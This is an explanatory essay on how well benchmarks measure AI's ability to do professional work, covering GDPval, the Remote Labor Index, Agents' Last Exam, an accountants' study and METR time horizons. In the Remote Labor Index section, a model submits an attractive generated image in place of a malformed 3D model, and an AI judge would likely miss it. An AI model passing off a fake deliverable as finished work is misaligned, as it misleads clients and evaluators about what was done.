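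Wan and colleagues compared ten models' rankings on each occupation's test with their rankings on GDPval's tasks for the same occupation. The average rank correlation was 0.67. The occupational tests predicted GDPval performance as well as or better than general benchmarks in most comparisons, although only seven of nine results were statistically significant. A short accountancy test thus seems to predict performance on accounting tasks a little better than a general exam does.

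With only ten models, a correlation of 0.67 for a single occupation is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. The models were also old or cheap, such as GPT-4.1, o3 and Llama 3.3, because the researchers wanted to limit costs. The advantage over general tests might be larger or smaller among the leading models of late 2026, which differ less in ability.

Models ranked similarly from one work activity to the next, which fits Zhu's finding of one dominant factor. This makes it hard for a specialised test to predict work scores much better than a general one, because if the same model comes first in teaching, programming and record-keeping, a test of any of them will identify it.

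### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI takes the idea of a general factor further by giving each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It does so mainly because benchmarks soon reach *saturation*, when the best models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks. It uses a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams, as long as enough students sat both.

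Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. A model with capability C should score

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α. When capability equals difficulty the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises as capability passes that point. Epoch AI estimates C for every model, and D and α for every benchmark, by finding the values that best fit all the known scores together. Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, show the effect of the slope:

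| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. It includes only models with at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, since a score near 0% or 100% is little evidence of how able a model is.

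The index assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, admits that this assumption is not true and defends it as the simplest one to try. In the paper's data, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. An employer who wanted an AI programmer would have learned more from the coding benchmark than from the index.

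The best evidence that the index is relevant to work is its fit with METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can finish. Ho and colleagues found that the index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. Combining many exams seems to predict time horizons better than relying on one. But the comparison covers models of different ages, and newer models tend to score higher on both measures, which may explain part of the fit. The time-horizon tasks are also mostly in software, where results are easy to check.

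A general index is only as general as the benchmarks in it. Wan and colleagues cite an estimate that mathematics and coding account for about 40% of the effort spent on benchmarking AI agents, although the related occupations make up only 3.5% of American jobs. If the benchmarks in an index have a similar bias, a model could rise quickly on it while improving slowly at nursing administration. Epoch AI's separate scores for mathematics and software would not reveal this difference in pace, because they are scaled to grow at the same overall rate as the general index, according to its *Domain-specific ECI*. Epoch AI's *FAQ* also warns that developers can optimise their models for benchmarks, which would make the index overestimate the models' capabilities.

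The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects to treating points on the ECI as equal amounts of ability. It compares them to IQ points, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130, because the size of each step depends on the statistical model. Epoch AI partly agrees, noting that other things people care about need not rise in a straight line with the ECI. The ECI could therefore rise steadily while usefulness at work grows slowly for years and then suddenly, or quickly at first and then slowly.

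The official index is also fitted only to AI models, so it doesn't include a score for graduates. Putting people and AI on a single scale would be difficult because AI tends to do worst on the types of question that people found easiest in the study by Kelly and colleagues.

### Medical exams and real patients

Every result so far compares one benchmark with another. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether medical knowledge that shows up in exams helps people. Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, ran this randomised trial at Oxford with 1,298 members of the British public. Each participant read a scenario, such as a young man developing a severe headache after a night out, and imagined facing it at home. They named the medical conditions that might explain it and chose what to do, on a five-point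 scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

Participants in three of the groups consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models.

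| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing an action, and they did worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

The transcripts show mistakes by both users and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out important symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description. Even when a model suggested the right condition, users often failed to pick it out. The models proposed 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were correct, so people without medical training had to choose from a mostly wrong list. The models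 could also be inconsistent, as when two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The users don't deserve all the blame for this. Doctors also see patients who leave out symptoms, and part of their job is asking the right questions, which written exams don't test. Even when the models had the whole scenario, they were much worse at advising what to do than at diagnosing, which suggests that naming a disease and judging its urgency are partly separate skills.

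The researchers then checked whether an exam would have predicted this result. They tested the models on 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions, and found that the models' scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. Using an AI to play the patient didn't predict the result well either. The simulated patients did better than real people, and the two groups' results correlated only weakly.

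The trial is limited evidence about AI in 2026 because all three models it tested date from 2024. Current models may be much better at asking about missing symptoms and at giving one clear recommendation. With only three models and ten scenarios, the trial is also weak evidence about how exam scores and usefulness are related across AI models in general. It measured how well AI helps people without medical training, but a short timeline depends more on whether AI can do a professional's work itself. Repeating the trial with a newer model could show whether the problem has gone away, which the model's MedQA score could not. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2026), Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, compared testing AI with real users to the clinical trials that new drugs must pass.

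## Test AI on tasks taken from professional jobs

A more direct way to find out whether AI can do a graduate's work is to give it some of that work and judge the results. Since 2025, several groups have built benchmarks that do this. By late 2026, the best models scored 100% on one and 12% on another, so both sides of the debate about timelines can cite a score that supports their view. Much of the difference comes from how the testers designed the benchmarks.

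### What testers have to decide

Testers can buy work already done for a client, or pay professionals to write new tasks that resemble their jobs. Completed work comes with a real brief and price. New tasks can cover occupations whose real documents are confidential, but their writers may make them tidier or harder than the actual job. The choice of occupations also matters. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compared agent benchmarks with classifications of human work and found that developers focus on different areas from those with most of the labour and economic value.

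The tester must also decide what information to give the model. Most benchmarks supply everything the task requires and nothing else. Some add irrelevant files, like those on an office computer. *ShellBench* (2026) reports that AutomationBench, a set of 600 business workflows in simulated software, deliberately includes misleading records. Fewer benchmarks leave out information that a worker would have to notice was missing or ask for.

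The tester then needs a way to mark the work. Experts can compare it with a professional's version without knowing which is which. This lets them consider clarity and taste, but experts are slow and often disagree. Using a rubric (a list of points that good work must contain) is cheaper, especially if another AI model does the checking. A computer program is cheaper still and always gives the same result, but it can only mark verifiable tasks. With a rubric or a program, the tester also chooses whether to give partial credit or to count only work that meets every requirement.

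### Office documents, judged by experts

In autumn 2025, OpenAI published *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which mostly tests whether AI can produce the documents that office workers produce. It covers 44 mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and an expert would need about seven hours on average to complete one. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a customer. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm turns two field reports into a report on an insurance claim.

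For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, spending over an hour on each comparison. They agreed with each other 71% of the time. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because the models have recognisable writing styles and Grok's work occasionally included its name.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the professional's or better. OpenAI built the test, so the win by a competitor's model makes bias towards OpenAI's products less of a worry. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the top score had reached 74% by February 2026. Experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work in 60% of comparisons and called 14% a tie. Two equally good professionals who tied that often would each score 57% (half of the 86% that had a winner, plus the ties), so the model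 was well ahead of the professionals on these tasks.

That figure is old for this field. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists several tests of professional work but not GDPval. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, in which an AI judge compares models with each other. Since that version includes no human work, it can't measure how far ahead of people the models now are, though they have very probably passed 74%.

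When more experts reviewed GPT-5's losing entries, they most often judged the work acceptable but worse than the human's. They rated about 29% of the entries as bad or catastrophic. Roughly 3% were catastrophic, a category for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In another 23% of cases, they preferred the model's work to the human's.

Graders might be giving too much credit for an attractive layout. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* pointed out that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain text but 48% on PowerPoint slides. But Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations than the slide tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of format.

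Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a professional would save by trying the model first. Let H be the time the professional needs to do the task alone, R the time needed to review the model's attempt, M the model's own working time and w the share of attempts that are good enough. If the professional redoes every failed task from scratch, the average time is

M + R + (1 − w)H.

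On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as a person, so M was around 4.5 minutes, and w was 39%. The total is about 360 minutes, so the professional works only 1.12 times as fast as before. If w rose to 74% and nothing else changed, the professional would work about 1.85 times as fast. Even with a model that never failed, the speedup would be only about 3.6 times if somebody still spent 109 minutes checking each piece of work. The formula underestimates the benefit of using the model in that professionals can often repair a poor draft faster than they can start again, but it also leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

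GDPval tells the model exactly what to do. To see how much this helps, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. This is some evidence that Aschenbrenner's "onboarding problem" still existed in 2025, although nobody has published the same experiment with a leading model of late 2026.

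### Whole projects, judged as a client would judge them

*Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 commissions that freelancers had already completed, most of them from experienced workers on the freelance platform Upwork. The projects include architectural drawings, product animations, music, data analysis and video games. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large projects raised the averages to 28.9 hours and about $633.

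Mazeika and colleagues have three human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the freelancer's. The evaluators decide by majority vote whether the AI's work fulfils the brief at least as well, and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*. Mazeika and colleagues chose this overall judgement after trying detailed rubrics and finding that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. Agreement between evaluators was above 94%. Unlike the experts in GDPval, they know which version is the professional reference, which might make them harsher on the AI.

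When Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. *RLI* found poor quality, such as childlike drawings, in 45.6% of the failed projects, and incomplete work, such as videos that stopped too early, in 35.7%. Some projects failed in more than one way. Agents did best at sound effects, logos, advertisements and written reports.

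Claude Fable 5 has the top score in the latest published results, which the newsletter Import AI (2026) dates to July 2026. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives that score as 15.8%, while Import AI gives 16.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

Some of the increase since 2025 comes from better test conditions. The first agents had one hour and $30 per project, often without suitable software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. A second agent also criticised their work before they submitted it. These changes make the test a better measure of what AI can do, but they also make the models seem to have improved faster than they did. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is better evidence of improvement in the models, since both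 had the new set-up.

Even the best work often failed a close inspection. Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring much more convincingly than earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. For a bathroom renovation, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture that was supposed to show the 3D model, but the actual model was malformed and had no surface textures.

An AI judge would probably have missed the fake picture. The Center for AI Safety built one and calibrated it to match human evaluators' marks for older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, almost three times the rate from human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, more than twice the human evaluators' rate. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. AI marking therefore seems good enough to show which model is better, at least for this kind of work, but it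 can greatly overstate how many clients would be satisfied.

The automation rate counts wins and ties against one professional's work, so a second freelancer of the same standard could score little more than 50%. As with GDPval, 100% is therefore the wrong figure for the human level. AI was still far below 50% in July. The projects also lean heavily towards visual and audio work, partly because evaluators had to judge the results in a web browser. Kelly and colleagues also found that vision was AI's main weakness in Humanity's First Exam. The 15.8% is therefore less informative about accounting or policy analysis than about animation.

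### Professional software, marked by a program

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), from a team led by the University of California, Berkeley, covers many more fields and uses hardly any human judges. It contains 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, from tax filings to brain imaging. Practitioners contributed projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks. The agent works on a virtual computer with the relevant software installed, and a program compares the result with a hidden reference.

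This kind of marking limits which tasks the exam can include. Sun and colleagues would reject a request to design a role-playing game with monsters, because nothing determines whether the result is correct. They would accept a request to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the maps, characters and events. Although the exam covers many professions, it favours the verifiable part of each, so scores may rise faster than AI's ability to do the rest of the job.

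The usual marking scheme starts with a condition that the work must meet. If an agent plans the path of a cutting tool, for instance, the tool must not collide with anything. Work that fails this condition gets zero. Work that passes gets a score for quality, and only a full score counts as a pass. At launch in June 2026 the strongest combination of model and software was GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex:

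| Difficulty | Full passes | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest tier (67 tasks) | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Middle tier (55 tasks) | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Hardest tier (38 tasks) | 0.0% | 11.2% |
| All public tasks | 24.0% | – |

A few other combinations passed one task, or 2.6% of the hardest tier. Strict marking explains part of the low result in the easiest tier, where agents earned nearly two-thirds of the available credit, but much less of the low result in the hardest tier, where they earned about a ninth.

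Sun and colleagues found that in roughly three-quarters of its failures, Opus 4.7 had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach, and they concluded that it lacked specialist knowledge. It tended to improvise a script instead of using the software a professional would use. That gap in knowledge is surprising given AI's high marks on knowledge exams. But knowing how engineers usually prepare a particular file differs from knowing the science that GPQA tests, and it probably appears less often in textbooks.

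Scores have since risen quickly. In November 2026, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, with full passes on 45.9% of 122 tasks and an average score of 77.4%. Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 followed with 43.4% each. The best score is nearly double that of five months earlier, but the revised exam has a different selection of tasks, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. The leaderboard also includes no human score, so it can't show whether a graduate with the same tools would pass more than 45.9%.

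A percentage score on this exam can be misleading without its marking rule. In its announcement, OpenAI reports 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra without stating whether partial credit counts. Snorkel AI lists the same model at 42.6% for full passes and 73.1% with partial credit. Since 59.3% is far above every full-pass rate on either leaderboard, it is probably an average score with partial credit, perhaps on another version of the exam.

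### Professionals who take the same test

GDPval and the RLI compare AI with work that professionals did earlier, at their own pace. A study published in October 2026 instead gave professionals and AI the same tasks under test conditions, and AI did much better.

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes how Mercor, which sells data for evaluating AI, tested twelve licensed accountants. Mercor calls them junior, though they averaged about five and a half years of experience. They worked through four month-end closing tasks, which involve finding the right numbers in a company's files, doing the calculations and delivering a table of results. The tasks were simplified from Mercor's own accounting benchmark.

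| | Accountants without AI | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | about 37% on average, ranging from 0% to about 90% | 100% on all 20 attempts |
| Time per attempt | mostly 30 to 180 minutes | under 10 minutes |
| Cost per requirement met | $10.35 | $0.21 |

Claude was about 49 times cheaper when the accountants' time is valued at the median American wage for their occupation. This calculation covers only producing the table, so a firm that also paid a person to check Claude's work would save less, as in the GDPval calculation. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but could not because the models already scored 100% on their own, which left no room for improvement.

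In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 became the first model to beat the accountants' average. GPT-5 then scored about 69%, and by autumn 2026 several models scored at or near 100%. On this kind of task, AI went from worse than a typical accountant to better than the best of the twelve in about eighteen months.

Barton gives several reasons why the result does not make accountants replaceable. Scoring well requires searching through files, following instructions closely and never overlooking a detail, which are the things models do best. The task writers had designed the tasks to defeat AI, with realistic traps that build on one another, so a single missed number could ruin most of the score. They expected a junior accountant to get about 30% and a mid-level one 55%. The participants also had no colleagues to ask and no knowledge of the company, and the study left out clients, judgement about which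 questions to ask, and everything else an accountant learns on the job.

These are good reasons to doubt that accountants get only 37% of their ordinary work right, and their employers would have noticed if they did. These reasons don't undermine the comparison, since Claude faced the same traps with the same lack of context. Mercor has a commercial interest in attention to its benchmarks. Twelve people and four tasks are a small sample, but a gap between 37% and 100% is too large to be due to chance.

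### Why the scores range from near zero to 100%

The tests use such different rules that their percentages do not belong on one scale:

| Test | What counts as success | Early best score | Latest best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts rate the work at least as good as a professional's | 47.6% (autumn 2025) | 74% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | A client would accept it, and it is at least as good as the freelancer's | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |
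| Agents' Last Exam | A program finds every requirement met | 24.0% (June 2026) | 45.9% (November 2026, revised tasks) |
| Mercor's accounting study | Share of requirements met | near 0% (GPT-4o) | 100% (October 2026) |

All-or-nothing marking can make competent work look hopeless. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each of them 95% of the time, independently of the others. With partial credit it scores 95%. The chance that it meets all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The same calculation for other levels of accuracy shows how sensitive the strict score is:

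| Chance of meeting each requirement | Tasks with all 20 met |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A model that improves from 80% to 90% on single requirements still scores low under strict marking, while an improvement from 95% to 99% more than doubles its score. A low score is therefore weak evidence that AI is far from doing the work, and a sudden rise in the score is weak evidence of a sudden rise in ability. Real errors tend to cluster in certain tasks, as Kelly and colleagues found with easy questions, so models usually complete more tasks without error than this calculation predicts.

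Which rule is better depends on who will use the work. An employee who checks and corrects a draft can save time with one that is 95% right. A firm that wants to send the work straight to a client needs all of it to be right, and so does an agent whose next step depends on the last. The strict score is more relevant to a forecast that AI will do most of a graduate's work with little supervision, provided that people face the same standard. Few testers have checked how people would do by that standard. The accountants' results suggest that many professionals would also do badly if they had to work alone and one mistake could fail the whole task.

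Task selection has an equally large effect. GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers fields such as chip design, quantitative trading and AI research, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reported a best score of 12% in early November. Kan, Megalaa and Patel expect most early revenue from AI to come from a few fields in which the best models are worth their high price, and they think it is a mistake to choose tasks by share of GDP. Their choice makes sense for tracking the leading models, but it makes GDPx a poor guide to the average graduate's job because few graduates work in fields like chip design.

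Scores can differ just as much within one line of work, so someone could find evidence both that AI can "do finance" and that it can't. Claude got everything right on Mercor's four accounting tasks, but the best score on Snorkel AI's site for MBABench 2.0, where agents build financial models in spreadsheets, was 15.8%.

Many benchmark makers revise their tasks until current models fail them, because a test that every model passes can't be used to compare them. Mercor used language models to help make the tasks harder in APEX-Agents, its benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work. According to *APEX-Agents* (2026), an experienced professional would need one to two hours for a typical task. Brand and Burnham could not tell how much making the tasks harder had also made them unrepresentative of ordinary work. A low score on such a test shows that people can still find tasks that AI fails,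 but not how common those tasks are in an office.

Low scores like these also tend to rise. The best model got 30% on APEX-Agents in February 2026, and Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* later showed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%. The later figure appears to come from a revised version of the benchmark, so the size of the rise is uncertain. An AI model marks the work on APEX-Agents, which raises the same concern about inflated marks as on the RLI. Brand and Burnham consider AI marking reasonable here because the rubrics list fairly objective facts.

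Missing context, by contrast, makes high scores look better than they are. In one task from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work from another company that sells AI data, a client called Anna wants to know whether to sell her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that on either date she would meet the residence requirement for a tax exemption on up to $250,000 of profit. It didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which would matter a lot if the sale fell through and she had to find another buyer. A good adviser would have warned her without being asked. The task would have been much easier if the instructions had told the agent to check for a deadline.

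AI is also improving on tests with untidy records. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, compared with 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model. But these tests, like GDPval and the RLI, still end when the agent hands in its work. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even if AI scored nearly perfectly, professionals would still be needed, but their work would shift to planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers already do with coding agents. Their argument is strongest for jobs where people spend much of the day finding out what the client wants, and weaker for jobs that consist mostly of well-defined requests, where the results for accounting and office documents already support a short timeline for much of the work.

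## Measure how long a task AI can finish

Aschenbrenner used METR's multi-step tasks to illustrate unhobbling. METR measures AI's ability in hours, which, unlike an exam score, has no maximum of 100%. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR doesn't count the time the model takes, which may be only minutes.

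### How METR calculates a time horizon

Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering. The quickest take a person a few seconds, such as giving a simple fact about a programming language. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that programmers needed about eight hours to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies, and that the hardest tasks, such as fixing the control algorithm of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip, take about 30 hours.

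Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method, which has four steps:

1. Time skilled people on each task. About four software engineers typically attempt it, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, so a single slow person affects it less than an ordinary average.) For 29% of the tasks METR had no valid timing, often because too few people succeeded, and it uses an expert's figure instead.
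2. Run the model several times on the same tasks with the same instructions. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. Fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time.
4. Read off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve has the formula

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. A more able model has a higher α, and β measures how fast success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the 50% horizon h satisfies log₂ h = α/β. Substituting this gives a more convenient form:

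ln(p / (1 − p)) = β log₂(h / t).

METR fits a separate curve to each model and publishes the results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The curves use the logarithm of task length, which assumes that every doubling in length adds the same amount of difficulty, whether from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty.

### Claude Opus 4.6 as an example

In February 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. These two figures are enough to reconstruct the whole curve. At 80% the odds of success are 4 to 1, and ln 4 is 1.386. The 50% horizon is 13.8 times the 80% horizon, which is 3.79 doublings. The slope is therefore

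β = 1.386 / 3.79 ≈ 0.37.

Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by e^(−0.37), or about 0.69. The same curve gives a task length for any other success rate:

| Success rate | Length of task for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| 20% | 200 hours |
| 50% | 14.5 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour 3 minutes |
| 90% | 14 minutes |
| 95% | 3 minutes |
| 99% | 9 seconds |

The first and last rows are unreliable because METR had no tasks anywhere near 200 hours long and its data provides very little evidence about 99% reliability. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the first time-horizon report, explains that the curve has too few parameters to fit its top, middle and bottom separately. If a model improves at very long tasks, the curve becomes flatter, and the estimated 80% horizon can fall even though the model hasn't become worse at any task.

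Measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in every band of task lengths, but METR's whole suite had 228 at the time. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

Horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method, which fits a logistic curve, to a collection of mathematical problems and also tried a curve on which success decays exponentially with the time humans take. The two curves ranked the models in much the same order. But an exponential curve through Opus 4.6's 50% point would put its 99% horizon at about 13 minutes, nearly 90 times the logistic estimate. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that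 even the 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude.

By March, METR had lowered its 14.5-hour estimate to about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The drop is probably due to the correction of a mistake in the fitting procedure. METR (2026) found that this correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, which is consistent with the 17% drop from 14.5 to 12 hours.

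### From two seconds to 27 hours

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| Best model at the time | March 2025 | about 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Best public models, on new tasks | November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

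METR's first report, in March 2025, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

Other figures roughly agree with the faster rate. Kwa wrote in January that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, or one doubling every 3.5 months. Growth from one hour to 27 hours in the 20 months to November 2026 is one doubling every 4.2 months, though the 27 hours come from a harder set of tasks, so the two figures are not quite comparable. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* had already calculated tenfold annual growth from METR's January figures. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward)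 took up a sizeable share of AI companies' computing, but no slowdown had appeared by November 2026.

METR has had to keep revising the set of tasks it uses to measure AI models. In January, METR (2026) increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Within weeks, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the new suite "nearly saturated". Saturation makes the highest estimates very uncertain, because when a model solves many of the hardest tasks, too few remain to show where its ability ends. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to eight or 20.

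Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but human timings for them are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to make one. The tasks that METR added in November have mostly estimated human times, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. (The "week" in that title is generous, since 27 hours is about three and a half eight-hour days.)

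Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. After seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she thought this was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her first guess, but it was measured on harder tasks, and the model might well have scored higher on the old ones.

### Whether the human times are accurate

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human timings are too poor to support any conclusion. The first report used 286 successful attempts on the 97 tasks that supplied most of its data, or about three per task. METR found the engineers mainly through its employees' professional contacts. It paid them by the hour, with bonuses for success and for being the fastest, so anyone who did not expect to be the fastest could earn more by working slowly. They also started each task without background knowledge. On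 tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

People who already know a project can finish tasks on it much faster. METR's staff were 5 to 18 times as fast as these engineers on problems from METR's own code. If the same ratio applied to the newest tasks, work that takes an outsider 27 hours would take an insider between 1.5 and 5.4 hours. The outsider's time is the better yardstick for a model's ability, because a model also starts without knowledge of the project, though the insider's time is more relevant to an employer who wants to replace an experienced member of staff.

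Defenders of the graph reply that such errors raise or lower the line without changing its slope. If every human time were five times too long, correcting the times would cut every horizon to a fifth but leave the doubling time the same. Witkin answers that the errors are probably uneven, because insiders might save far more time on long tasks than short ones. Solutions to some of the tasks are also public, so models may have memorised them.

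Suppose METR's timings were right for its shortest tasks and five times too long for its longest, with the error growing steadily in between. The tasks' lengths would then span 11 doublings instead of 13.3 (a factor of about 10,000), and a doubling time of seven months would become 8.5. Even an 18-fold error on the longest tasks would lengthen it only to about ten months. Kwa makes the same point without the numbers, and it seems right for the trend since 2019.

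The recent acceleration is much less certain because it covers a smaller range. Going from one hour to 27 hours takes only 4.75 doublings. If METR timed the one-hour tasks correctly but overestimated the length of the 27-hour tasks by a factor of five, only 2.4 doublings would remain, and the doubling time would be seven months instead of 3.6. Nobody has shown that METR made an error this large. But Tom Cunningham, another METR researcher, pointed out to Kwa that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a consistent error in estimating their length could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

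ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results in late November while treating the human times as uncertain. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two engineers, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's average also leaves out people who worked for hours and never finished, and accounting for these failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. This omission makes the published horizons too short, whereas most of Witkin's objections imply that they are too long. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger engineers to the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

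Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the assumption that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. They reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks, estimating how hard each task was for AI and comparing that with how long it took people. Difficulty rose by about the same amount with each doubling of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The time people spent reading instructions may be part of the reason, since it makes an easy task look longer without making it harder for a model.

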